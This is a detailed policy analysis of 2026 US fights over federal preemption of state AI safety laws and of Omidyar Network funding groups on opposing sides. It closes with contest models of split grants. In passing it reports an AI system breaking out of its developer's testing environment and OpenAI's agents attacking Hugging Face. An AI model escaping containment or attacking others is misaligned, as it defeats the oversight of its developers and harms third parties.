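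Anti-monopoly and consumer groups rejected the draft more firmly. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) and allies including the American Economic Liberties Project had written in May, apparently to Trahan, urging her to leave the negotiations. On 18 June more than 130 organisations and officials signed the letter that Demand Progress published. The signatories included AI Now, the American Economic Liberties Project, the Open Markets Institute and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 53. The Alliance for Secure AI also signed, but Encode, ARI and LawAI did not.

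The signatories praised the audits and the enforcement role for state attorneys general, but said Congress could pass both without preemption. They asked for a federal "floor". Under **floor preemption**, a federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive, while a ceiling overrides the stricter laws too. For example, if a federal law gives companies 72 hours to report an accident, a state that requires a report within 24 hours could keep its rule under a floor but not under a ceiling.

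Bullock and the signatories were therefore closer than their tone suggested, since both wanted the federal rules but objected to the state laws that would be given up in exchange. They disagreed about what trade would be fair. Bullock would have given up state laws on catastrophic risk for federal rules on the same subject, and he predicted that an "overwhelming majority" of the AI safety community would support or at least tolerate that. The signatories rejected any federal ceiling on state laws until Congress offered much stronger protection than the laws it overrode.

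The groups divided partly because their main concerns differed. An organisation that cares only about catastrophic risk loses little if a federal law overrides state rules on hiring algorithms. For TechEquity or a child-safety group, the same clause could remove the laws it values most without replacing them with anything comparable. Leicht, Bullock and the Alliance for Secure AI all focus on advanced AI, but they still disagreed because they had different expectations about what states would do next and how long Congress would take to produce a better offer.

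Legislators also opposed the draft. More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Hendrix reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) that Democrats who led a House commission on AI said the draft could not even "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". He listed two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, as supporters.

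### How the FRONTIER Act narrowed the trade

After collecting comments for seven weeks, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It kept only the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

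According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts their developers into three tiers.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a covered model | Publish a transparency report for each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a compliance audit every year |
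| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Let a licensed verification organisation (IVO) assess whether its precautions are good enough |

Under the bill, precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If an IVO finds that a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days or, after a fuller finding, for 90 days. The company could challenge the order in court. The summary lists no general duty to follow an IVO's advice, so the aide's promise in June seems not to have been kept.

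These emergency orders would also limit the government, because federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe only by issuing one. The sponsors had a recent example of officials using other powers. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock took no view on whether the danger justified this, but objected that officials had improvised with powers meant for other purposes and had denied the company due process.

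The new preemption clause covers transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and apply their general laws. State whistleblower rules also appear to fall outside the clause. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets, although the text forbids only "new substantive obligations", which might suggest that existing laws would survive.

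The sponsors narrowed the clause but made it permanent. Here is how it compares with the other federal proposals.

| Proposal | What states could not do | Duration | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Regulate AI specifically | Ten years, or five under the failed compromise | Essentially none |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Specifically regulate how companies develop models | Three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits |
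| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Add duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | No end date | Similar duties in three tiers, plus emergency orders |
| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 summary | Undercut the federal minimum | Not known | Full text not released |

### Praise with reservations

Trahan's office soon published *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release with statements from nine organisations: LawAI, Encode, Fathom, the Foundation for American Innovation, the Carnegie Endowment (through Leicht), the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Secure AI Now, the Alliance for a Better Future and the Canary Institute. Politicians choose friendly comments for their press releases, so the reservations in this one are more informative than the praise.

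Nathan Calvin, now at Encode, said the bill was "meaningfully better" than the June draft but that important issues remained. AVERI wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Bullock, who had opposed the draft, called the new bill the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere but still wanted changes. Leicht thought it was "actually worth going for".

Fathom, which had sponsored California's SB 813, wanted competing private verifiers who were accountable for real-world results. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had been an early critic of SB 1047, praised the bill as light-touch. This put him on the same side as Calvin, who had campaigned for SB 1047, though Calvin would probably have preferred stricter regulation.

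Public Knowledge changed its position the most. It opposed the June draft because it considered the preemption clause too broad, but backed the FRONTIER Act once the clause covered only catastrophic risk, according to another release from Trahan's office. This is the clearest evidence that the scope of preemption, rather than hostility to federal rules, drove some of the opposition in June.

ARI was less satisfied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, its president, Brad Carson, pointed out that preemption would start at once, while the market for private auditors would take years to develop. Companies could therefore be free of the state rules before a working federal substitute existed. He feared that loose drafting might extend the preemption clause to state laws that protect patients and consumers. He also objected that the clause had no end date,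 and that developers would decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model outweighed the risks.

The timing objection is strong, and even AVERI, which liked the bill, shared it. Congress could address it by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal rule takes effect. The objection about developers' own judgement is harder to fix, because requiring government approval for every release would create a licensing system, which many of the bill's supporters did not want.

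The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* raised a problem with the federal oversight offered in exchange for preempting state laws. The June draft gave CAISI money and its own legal status, whereas the July bill relied on a new under secretary of commerce with no comparable office or budget. The under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could bring those models under the law. If courts applied the preemption clause to smaller developers as well, states could not fill that gap with their own audit or transparency rules.

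The groups behind the June letter had mainly asked for federal standards that states could exceed, and the July bill still barred states from setting stricter rules. But their signatures don't show what each group thought of the revised text, and Public Knowledge's example suggests that some critics of the draft could have changed their minds.

### Where the open-source proponents stood

Mozilla had fought SB 1047, and a federal ban on state AI laws would have blocked similar bills. Yet in late 2025 Mozilla signed on to a campaign to preserve the states' power to pass such laws. Presumably it valued other state laws more than blocking another SB 1047, or feared that companies would escape regulation altogether.

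Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face did not sign the June letter, and Trahan's office quoted none of them in July. They may have had less at stake than in 2024. Most open-weight models fall below 10²⁶ operations, and an open developer could meet the duties in the bill's lowest tier before publishing the weights. The emergency orders are the part of the bill most likely to trouble them. An order could not recall published weights, so a commerce secretary worried about a powerful open model would have reason to act before its release, on weaker evidence than for a closed model.

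### The stalled talks in the Senate

Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Republican majority leader John Thune, Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in the Senate. They were discussing a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send in government auditors. The government might also be able to block an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court. The same part of the proposal would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

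This federal system would have been stronger than the FRONTIER Act in one respect, because it did not rely on private auditors. Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean, and President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules in any case.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, voiced concerns in September (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections. On 7 October, Cantwell published her own framework, which included a testing role for the federal government, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

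The elections had made compromise harder since the spring. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported in June that many Democrats preferred to wait until they might control the House and could take credit for the law. Some Republicans, such as Josh Hawley, did not want to give AI companies a victory. Disagreement among safety groups was therefore one of several obstacles, and probably not the largest.

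### From a ceiling to a floor

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that changed its preemption clause to a minimum standard, so state laws that protect people more than the federal bill would survive. The article also refers to a Democratic majority in the next House. It credits the release to Trahan alone, so it is unclear whether Obernolte, who had spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption, agreed to the change.

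It is too early to tell whether the change has won over any group, because Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November. But the change gives the signatories of the June letter the floor they asked for. It also weakens ARI's complaint about permanence, since states would no longer be prevented from acting. The wording will determine whether it closes the gap before federal audits begin. A state audit rule protects people more than a federal one that has not yet taken effect, but a court might compare the two laws as written. The change does not address ARI's concern about developers judging their own models.

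A federal floor also creates a practical difficulty, because someone has to decide which law is more protective. Illinois would require a frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $900 million of AI spending over three years to hire an auditor every year. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would not, because the company falls just short of its large tier. For a bigger company, the federal rules may be stricter about the quality of the audit. Illinois can keep its audits for the smaller company if a court compares the laws clause by clause, but if the court compares them as a whole, it could rule either way.

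The change also removes most of what industry stood to gain. Companies wanted a single rulebook, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had estimated that preemption would bring the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that was extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the association's assumptions. If federal law were only a floor, companies would face new federal duties and could still face 50 sets of stricter state ones. Safety groups would no longer have to give up state laws to get federal rules, but the bill's sponsors would need to find votes without the main incentive they had offered business and many Republicans.

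### How the predictions of 2025 turned out

So far, Hashim has been closer to right about bargaining power than Leicht and Ball. Congress offered no federal safety rules in July 2025, audits with broad preemption in June 2026, and audits with much narrower preemption a month later. Catastrophic risk continued to get attention despite worries about children and jobs. Waiting led to better offers, but this was partly luck. Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made advanced AI a more urgent subject, and neither side could have counted on that in October 2025.

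One of Leicht and Ball's concerns was industry money. Leading the Future, a pro-industry super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), received donations from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposed Public First, a pro-safety network backed by Anthropic, but in June 2026 both planned to support the same Oklahoma Republican, Kevin Hern.

Leicht and Ball's argument about the harm of delay seems to have held up better. More than a year after they proposed a deal, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, and the administration had restricted one company's model through improvised export controls. A broad deal in late 2025 might have prevented that by giving officials a proper procedure, although nobody can show that Congress would have passed one.

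Hashim predicted that a broad deal would fail and a narrow one could succeed. The June draft did fail to gain enough support. The July bill closely resembled his own proposal and won over Public Knowledge without an open break between safety groups and their allies, but it had not become law by the end of November. That counts somewhat against his optimism and more clearly against his 2025 bet that Congress would readily preempt laws on extreme risks alone, although four months that included an election are a short test. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

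Bullock predicted that most safety groups would accept replacing state catastrophic-risk laws with federal ones, and he was moderately accurate. LawAI and Encode responded warmly to roughly that arrangement, while ARI still wanted major changes.

The warning about betrayal remains untested because Encode and ARI never accepted the broad trade, but the next Congress may test it. Axios expected in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own framework instead of Trahan's bill. If that framework protects children and workers but leaves out audits of frontier models, safety groups will find out whether the allies they refused to abandon will also insist on audits.

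## Did the same funders pay for groups on both sides?

At least one funder supported groups on both sides of SB 1047. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, approved grants to Economic Security Project Action and EleutherAI two weeks apart in late 2023. The next year, the California arm of Economic Security Project Action co-sponsored the bill, and EleutherAI signed the August letter criticising it. Neither grant record mentions SB 1047, so the grants do not show that Omidyar Network paid for either campaign.

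### Which records count as evidence

The best evidence of a shared funder is a tax return, or a page where the funder or recipient reports the support. Even a documented grant counts as support for one side only if it came early enough to have helped in the dispute, its purpose was related to the dispute, and the recipient has taken a known position.

A looser search of other foundations' grants can mislead. Ford Foundation's *Core Support for the Mozilla Fellowships Program* records $3 million for the Mozilla Foundation, but Ford approved the grant in September 2025, about a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The Hewlett Foundation's *Economic Security Project* entry is dated 29 February 2024, three weeks after Wiener introduced the bill, and records $350,000 for the Economic Security Project, the charity linked to Economic Security Project Action. But the money was for a campaign about Direct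 File, a government service for filing tax returns online.

The Rockefeller Foundation's *Economic Security Project* entry lists a $100,000 grant to the charity for a meeting on publicly available AI resources, a subject close to CalCompute. The grant's term began on 1 September 2024, just after the legislature had passed SB 1047, so the money is very unlikely to have helped the bill pass.

A grant may also be recorded under another group's name, because small groups often receive money through a larger charity, called a fiscal sponsor. Omidyar Network lists Accountable Tech as a project of North Fund, and AI Now as a project of Aspiration. InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice* describes Encode as a project of Future Incubator, so a search of tax returns for Encode's name could miss money that reached it.

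The same checks would work for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, because it also publishes its grants.

### What a foundation's money can pay for

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one family or company. Under US law, it owes a penalty tax if it spends money on lobbying or earmarks a grant for lobbying. It may still give general support to a public charity that lobbies, as long as the two have not agreed to spend the money on lobbying. It may also fund a particular project if the grant is no larger than the project's non-lobbying budget. For example, if a charity plans a $500,000 project that includes $100,000 of lobbying, a foundation can give up to $400,000.

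This rule limits what the foundation's own dollars pay for more than it limits what the charity can do. If a foundation covers the rent and salaries, the charity can spend other donations on lobbying it could not otherwise have afforded. A foundation can therefore truthfully say it did not fund a campaign, even if the campaign would have been smaller without its support.

Charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying, so some have a separate advocacy arm, usually a 501(c)(4) organisation, that can lobby without those limits. The two organisations must keep separate accounts, but money can pass between them. Grantable, a database built from tax filings, shows that Economic Security Project Action gave about $482,000 in 2024 to what appears to be its sister charity. The charity has to spend that money under the stricter limits, so a transfer in this direction does not avoid the lobbying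 rules.

Omidyar Network consists of a foundation and a company, and the private-foundation rules do not apply to the company. Omidyar Network has openly paid for advocacy before. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it set up a fund to give 501(c)(4) money to groups campaigning for working people, which it described in *Omidyar Announces Economic Response Advocacy Fund Investment in 18 Advocacy Organizations*.

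In its 2024 tax return (*Form 990-PF*), the foundation, Omidyar Network Fund, answered "No" when asked whether it had tried to influence legislation and whether it had given cash to tax-exempt organisations other than charities. It reported no grant to Economic Security Project Action, so that group's latest grant presumably came from the company, or from the foundation in 2023.

The lobbying rules are therefore a much better defence of the EleutherAI grant, which the foundation paid to a charity, than of the money for Economic Security Project Action, which exists partly to lobby.

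### Omidyar Network's grants and the groups' positions

The table compares Omidyar Network's grants with positions the groups took in 2024 and 2026. The approved amounts come from two Omidyar Network lists that together run to March 2024, one of which is the list that includes EleutherAI. The payments come from the foundation's 2024 tax return. Some payments may be instalments of grants approved earlier, so adding the two columns could count the same money twice.

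| Recipient | Approved by March 2024 | Paid by the foundation in 2024 | Recorded position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Security Project Action | $750,000 (December 2022) and $400,000 (November 2023) | None | Its California arm co-sponsored SB 1047 and opposed the June 2026 federal draft |
| Encode | Not listed, but Encode has named Omidyar Network as a supporter | None under its own name | Co-sponsored SB 1047; praised the FRONTIER Act with reservations |
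| Accountable Tech | $100,000 (September 2023) and $250,000 (October 2023) | None | Supported SB 1047 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 (December 2023) | $250,000, general support | Criticised SB 1047 in a joint letter |
| Mozilla Foundation | Not listed | None | Mozilla criticised SB 1047 and asked Newsom for an alternative |
| Public Knowledge | $125,000 (October 2023) | $150,000, general support | Opposed the June 2026 draft, then backed the FRONTIER Act |
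| American Economic Liberties Project | $250,000 (May 2023) | $350,000, general support | Opposed the June 2026 draft |
| Open Markets Institute | $200,000 (March 2023) | $300,000, half of it for AI research and education | Opposed the June 2026 draft |
| AI Now | $100,000 (June 2023) | $150,000 | Opposed the June 2026 draft |
| Demand Progress Action | $100,000 (August 2023) and $200,000 (February 2024) | None | Demand Progress published the letter against the June 2026 draft |

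Omidyar Network's grants to EleutherAI and Economic Security Project Action are the strongest evidence that one funder paid groups on both sides. It approved Economic Security Project Action's grant on 28 November 2023 and EleutherAI's on 12 December, before Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It paid EleutherAI in two instalments of $125,000 during 2024, so both groups could have had Omidyar money while they were working on the bill. The tax return doesn't date the payments within the year, so it is unclear whether the second instalment came after EleutherAI signed the August letter.

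The approvals came before the bill was public. Omidyar Network may have known that Economic Security Project Action was interested in a public computing cluster, but it could not have known what EleutherAI would say about the bill, because its text did not yet exist.

The grants also seem too small to have decided either group's policy. According to Grantable, Economic Security Project Action had revenue of about $2.5 million in 2023 and $4.6 million in 2024. The $400,000 grant equals 16% of its 2023 revenue or 9% of its 2024 revenue. Losing the grant would have hurt, but the group had other donors. It also works on much besides AI, and the list does not give the grant's purpose. The earlier $750,000 grant appears among grants to labour groups and economic think tanks, so it probably had little to do with AI.

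The purpose of the EleutherAI grant is somewhat clearer. The return records it as general support, which EleutherAI could use for almost any of its work. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open technology, lists a plan by Omidyar to develop open datasets for training AI "by supporting organisations such as Eleuther". Signing a joint letter about a Californian bill costs very little compared with building datasets.

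Omidyar Network probably supported both EleutherAI and Economic Security Project Action to make AI developers less dependent on a few large companies. EleutherAI worked on open training data and Economic Security Project Action wanted a public computing cluster, each of which would reduce that dependence. SB 1047 combined the cluster with new duties for developers, and EleutherAI praised the cluster but objected to the duties. A funder worried about power concentration could reasonably have supported both groups without expecting them to disagree about a bill on catastrophic risks.

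### Mozilla was a partner more than a grantee

Mozilla was a more prominent critic of SB 1047 than EleutherAI, but the Omidyar Network grants on record for Mozilla are older. Using figures from tax filings, InfluenceWatch, a database critical of left-leaning donors, lists a grant of $1,588,820 to the Mozilla Foundation in 2019 and three more totaling $1,357,000 in 2020. If these figures are right, the last grant came about four years before Mozilla's August 2024 letter, so the money cannot plausibly have been meant for the dispute over the bill.

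The two organisations' own pages mostly show them giving money together. Along with other donors, they ran the Responsible Computing Challenge, which pays universities to teach ethics to computer science students. Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge* lists $3.5 million in prizes between 2018 and 2021. An announcement from Omidyar Network covers $2.47 million in awards to 17 undergraduate programmes. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla announces 15 new Responsible Computing Challenge awardees in the US* (2023) adds another $2,225,000. Some of the 2019 and 2020 grants may have been Omidyar Network's contribution to these prizes, which would explain the grants' size, but this is a guess.

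Two days after the last of these announcements, Mozilla Foundation (2023) said it was joining nine other philanthropies, including Omidyar Network, in a $200 million initiative on AI. MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* explains that the ten funders would align their grants and coordinate new actions. Their priorities included democracy, workers' rights and research on monopoly in the technology industry. Mozilla was therefore helping to choose which AI groups received money. The partners did not end up agreeing on SB 1047, since Omidyar Network was supporting one of the bill's sponsors and Mozilla criticised the bill.

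Mozilla's legal structure also makes it hard to trace its policy to a grant. The Mozilla Foundation owns the Mozilla Corporation, and both use the Mozilla name. Google pays the corporation to be the default search engine in Firefox, according to another InfluenceWatch entry. Google also opposed SB 1047, so if Mozilla did follow a funder's wishes, they were more likely Google's than Omidyar Network's. But Mozilla objected that the bill would help large companies, which is some reason to doubt that it was acting for Google.

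### Encode and the pooled youth fund

On an undated page, Encode Justice, now Encode, thanks Omidyar Network for its support but gives no amount. InfluenceWatch claims that Omidyar Network was the main funder of Encode's early work, which concerned surveillance and the use of AI in criminal justice. If so, the support began before Encode became known for its work on catastrophic risks.

Encode's later *Donate* page no longer names Omidyar Network, but it does name the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, which Omidyar Network finances with other donors. Omidyar Network's *First of its kind fund to power youth leadership in responsible technology* (2023) says that 11 partners put in $1.5 million at the start. According to the Susan Crown Exchange, another partner, the fund makes awards of $50,000 to $125,000, and only to organisations eligible as public charities. Omidyar Network therefore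 still helps support Encode indirectly, but its share of one award must be small, and other donors help decide on the awards.

Encode's other funders include the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future of Life Institute also campaigned for SB 1047, so it was funding a group on its own side. Encode says it accepts no money from corporations or from executives at frontier AI companies, though ordinary employees of those companies have donated.

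Another of Encode's funders, the Heising-Simons Foundation, belonged to the same $200 million initiative as Mozilla, which was on the opposite side from Encode. This does not mean that Heising-Simons paid for Mozilla's work.

### Omidyar Network's own position on the bills

In August 2025 Omidyar Network took sides itself by endorsing 17 Californian bills, including SB 53 (Omidyar Network, 2025). It called the endorsements its most significant work on state legislation so far. It listed SB 53 under worker protection and described only the bill's CalCompute and whistleblower provisions, without mentioning catastrophic risk. In the same announcement it named Economic Security Project Action as a partner and said it had invested more than $10 million in Californian organisations in 18 months.

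When Newsom signed SB 53 in September, Omidyar Network (2025) thanked seven organisations by name, including Encode and Economic Security Project Action. Its chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, said the law completed "two years of thoughtful work". That period would include SB 1047, so he apparently saw the vetoed bill as part of the same effort. This makes it more likely that Omidyar Network sympathised with the bill's sponsors in 2024, but it doesn't show that Omidyar Network endorsed the bill.

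Omidyar Network also owns shares in Anthropic, which these bills would regulate. At the start of 2024, it and the Ford and Nathan Cummings foundations bought small stakes in the company for a combined $7.5 million, as ImpactAlpha's *Omidyar Network, Kapor and SF foundations commit $25 million* reported. Kubzansky said their main request was that workers have a say when companies adopt AI.

Omidyar Network's shares in Anthropic create a conflict of interest, because Anthropic sought changes to SB 1047 and later supported SB 53. A shareholder might prefer a weak law, or a strict one that hurts Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. But Omidyar Network was funding Economic Security Project Action before it bought the shares, and its reasons for liking SB 53 match its older interest in workers and competition. The shares are worth disclosing whenever it comments on AI laws, though they explain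 little about which groups it chose to support.

### Overlaps in the EU and in the preemption fight

Omidyar Network's grant to EleutherAI cannot explain what EleutherAI asked for in the EU, because the grant came later. EleutherAI and its allies published their joint paper on open-source AI while negotiators were still arguing over the foundation-model rules. Omidyar Network approved the grant on 12 December 2023, days after the negotiators reached a deal. The timing suggests that the funder chose a group whose outlook it already liked.

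More of Omidyar Network's grantees took part in the disputes over federal preemption. Omidyar Network opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, as did the American Economic Liberties Project and Encode. The groups it had funded agreed less in 2026. Six of those in the table opposed the June draft, while Encode and Public Knowledge later welcomed the FRONTIER Act.

This split was milder than the one over SB 1047, since the groups were responding to different texts. The known grants predate both texts by about two years, so they show that the groups had shared funders, but not necessarily that those funders paid for this campaign.

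The Carnegie Endowment is weak evidence that Omidyar Network's foundation funded both sides. Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht supported the June draft that the other grantees opposed, but the foundation's $110,000 grant to Carnegie in 2024 was for a survey about AI in California. That grant has no visible connection with Leicht's work on federal law, and his opinion isn't necessarily Carnegie's.

### Does one funder create an echo chamber?

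Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry group Chamber of Progress, told Pluribus News that Omidyar Network's strategy was to invest in several non-profits that could create "kind of an echo chamber" (*Omidyar Network funding pro-regulation groups to counter Big Tech lobbying*). A legislator who hears the same view from five groups may think they reached it independently, but if one donor funds all five, their agreement is weaker evidence of wide support.

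Anamitra Deb, a senior vice president at Omidyar Network, replied that technology companies were tilting policy away from the public interest and that Omidyar Network's spending was "tiny drops in the bucket" compared with theirs. Grantees said they made their own decisions. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action praised Omidyar Network for bringing advocates together and then "trusting us to lead". Her remark supports the grantees' claim of independence, but it also supports the critics, because a funder that regularly brings its grantees together makes it easier for them to agree.

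Kovacevich's criticism fits the Tech Oversight Project's December 2023 letter on AI monopolies. That year Omidyar Network had approved grants totalling $950,000 to the project and three of the other signatories: Accountable Tech, the American Economic Liberties Project and the Open Markets Institute. It approved the Tech Oversight Project's $150,000 on 1 December. The four groups would probably have agreed anyway, since opposing monopolies is their main purpose, but a reader who assumed they were unconnected would have been misled.

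The campaign for SB 53 also fits the criticism fairly well. Of the seven organisations that Omidyar Network thanked, at least six had received its support. Encode had said so, and Pluribus News listed four others as recipients, along with California Common Cause, the parent of the sixth. Deb told Pluribus News that one immediate measure of success was "how many bills we can get signed". By that measure Omidyar Network did well in 2025, when Newsom signed nine of the bills it had endorsed. A funder with this goal has a reason to prefer grantees that will support the same bills.

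Even so, the SB 53 campaign extended well beyond Omidyar Network's grantees, and the committee listed more than 50 supporters. Omidyar Network also published its endorsements and named its partners, so the connection was easy to find.

The dispute over SB 1047 is the best evidence in Omidyar Network's favour. Omidyar Network had funded three groups that were promoting the bill, but it had also funded EleutherAI, which publicly criticised it. EleutherAI would have been a poor choice if the funder had wanted all its grantees to support AI regulation. But this shows only that Omidyar Network did not make agreement on SB 1047 a condition of its money, not that it wanted its grantees to debate the bill or even noticed that they were doing so.

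The federal dispute of 2026 supports the same reading, but less strongly, because the groups had probably received their Omidyar Network money too long before to feel much pressure from it.

Kovacevich's complaint also applies to industry. A large company can speak for itself and through several trade associations, as OpenAI can through the Business Software Alliance. But trade associations usually say that they represent an industry, while non-profits seldom say in their letters who pays their staff.

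Legislators could deal with both problems by asking every organisation that takes a position to name its largest funders or members. California's lists of supporters and opponents omit this information, so a legislator who wants to know how many independent groups are on each side has to check the names against grant records and tax returns. Some of those returns appear only after the vote. For example, Omidyar Network's foundation could not report its 2024 payments to EleutherAI until the year ended, after Newsom had vetoed SB 1047.

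## What does it cost a funder when its grantees oppose each other?

Omidyar Network probably did not plan to fund both sides of SB 1047, but some funders divide their money in a way that makes such conflicts likely. Holden Karnofsky defended this practice at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which he co-founded, in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, such as preventing global catastrophes or protecting farm animals. **Worldview diversification** means putting substantial money, though not necessarily equal amounts, behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

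Karnofsky thought it could be a mistake to put all the money behind the worldview that seems best if the funder is very uncertain and if extra money for one cause soon achieves less. He guessed that ten times as much money for a cause such as AI risk might accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose a funder has ten equal shares to divide among ten worldviews. One share does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others. Giving all ten shares to the best one only doubles its result, to 10 units, whereas giving one share to each produces 14.

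Karnofsky had other reasons for funding several causes. People with different values who did not know which of them would become rich might agree that whoever did should also support the others' causes. A funder that keeps staff and contacts in several fields can change direction quickly when its views change. He recommended the policy to large funders, but not to someone who gives $100,000 a year or who is confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

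The sum of 14 assumes that no grant makes another less useful. That is reasonable for hens and malaria, since keeping hens out of cages does not make bed nets less effective. In AI policy the assumption can fail. A funder may be unsure whether catastrophes or concentrated power are the greater danger, and support the best group working on each. If a bill then holds developers responsible for modified copies of their models, one group may campaign for the clause and the other against it. Karnofsky did not discuss this case, in which the funder has paid both groups and each achieves less because of the other.

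### Do equal grants cancel out?

Equal grants to both sides can change the result, depending on how money affects a political contest. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the best-known model in 1980. In its simplest form, a side's chance of winning is its share of total spending. If others spend 1 unit for a bill and 5 against it, the bill passes with probability 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. If a funder adds 2 units to each side, the probability becomes 3/(3 + 7), or 30%. The equal grants help the supporters because they triple the supporters' budget but add only 40% to the opponents'.

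*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) proposed an alternative in which the supporters' chance depends only on the gap in spending. That chance is 1/(1 + e^(k × gap)), where the gap is the opponents' spending minus the supporters', and k sets how strongly the gap matters. If k is about 0.4, the bill starts with the same 17% chance. Adding 2 to each side leaves the gap at 4 and the chance at 17%, so the grants cancel out.

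| Funder's grants | Total for and against | Chance of passing, Tullock's model | Chance of passing, difference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 5 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 to supporters | 3 and 5 | 37.5% | 30.9% |
| 2 to opponents | 1 and 7 | 12.5% | 8.2% |
| 2 to each | 3 and 7 | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| 4 to supporters | 5 and 5 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

In Tullock's model, equal grants always move the supporters' chance of winning towards 50%, so they help whichever side has less money. A funder with 4 to give could keep that chance at 17% only by dividing the money in the same ratio as the two sides' existing funds, giving about 0.67 to the supporters and 3.33 to the opponents.

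In Tullock's model, a side that spends nothing is certain to lose if its opponent spends anything, but in the difference model it still has some chance. Hirshleifer thought that ratio models like Tullock's suited contests under nearly ideal conditions, including full information, and that the difference model suited contests in which information is poor and the stronger side gets tired or distracted. Lawmaking looks more like the second kind, since a legislator may vote for a bill that nobody has lobbied for. But the difference model also implies that a $100,000 gap matters as much when both campaigns spend about $10 million as when one spends $100,000 and the other spends nothing, which is hard to believe.

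The figures in the table also assume that a dollar is equally effective for both sides. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) describes versions of Tullock's model without this assumption. If each dollar of opposition counts double, equal grants still raise the supporters' chance in the example from 9% to 18%. In the difference model, the same change means that equal grants hurt the supporters, because the 2 that the opponents receive counts as 4. Equal grants therefore cancel exactly only if the difference model holds and a dollar is equally effective for both sides.

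Spending may hardly affect who wins some contests. Jia and colleagues explain that Tullock's model can raise each side's spending to a power, and that as this power approaches zero the contest becomes a lottery. With a power of 0.1, supporters who spend 1 against their opponents' 5 have a 46% chance of winning, and equal grants to both sides raise it only to 48%. If politics is that unpredictable, a funder need not worry much about whom its grants help.

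### Does spending decide policy?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed lobbying on 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between money and success. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, and 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy.

One reason is that most sides included both rich and poor groups, so a wealthy group's opponents usually had wealthy allies too, as Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues explain in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*. Strong campaigns also tend to provoke strong opposition. The examples above for both contest models assume that nobody else changes their spending when the funder makes its grants. If a grant to one side prompts another donor to help the other side, the funder has less influence on the result even though total spending grows.

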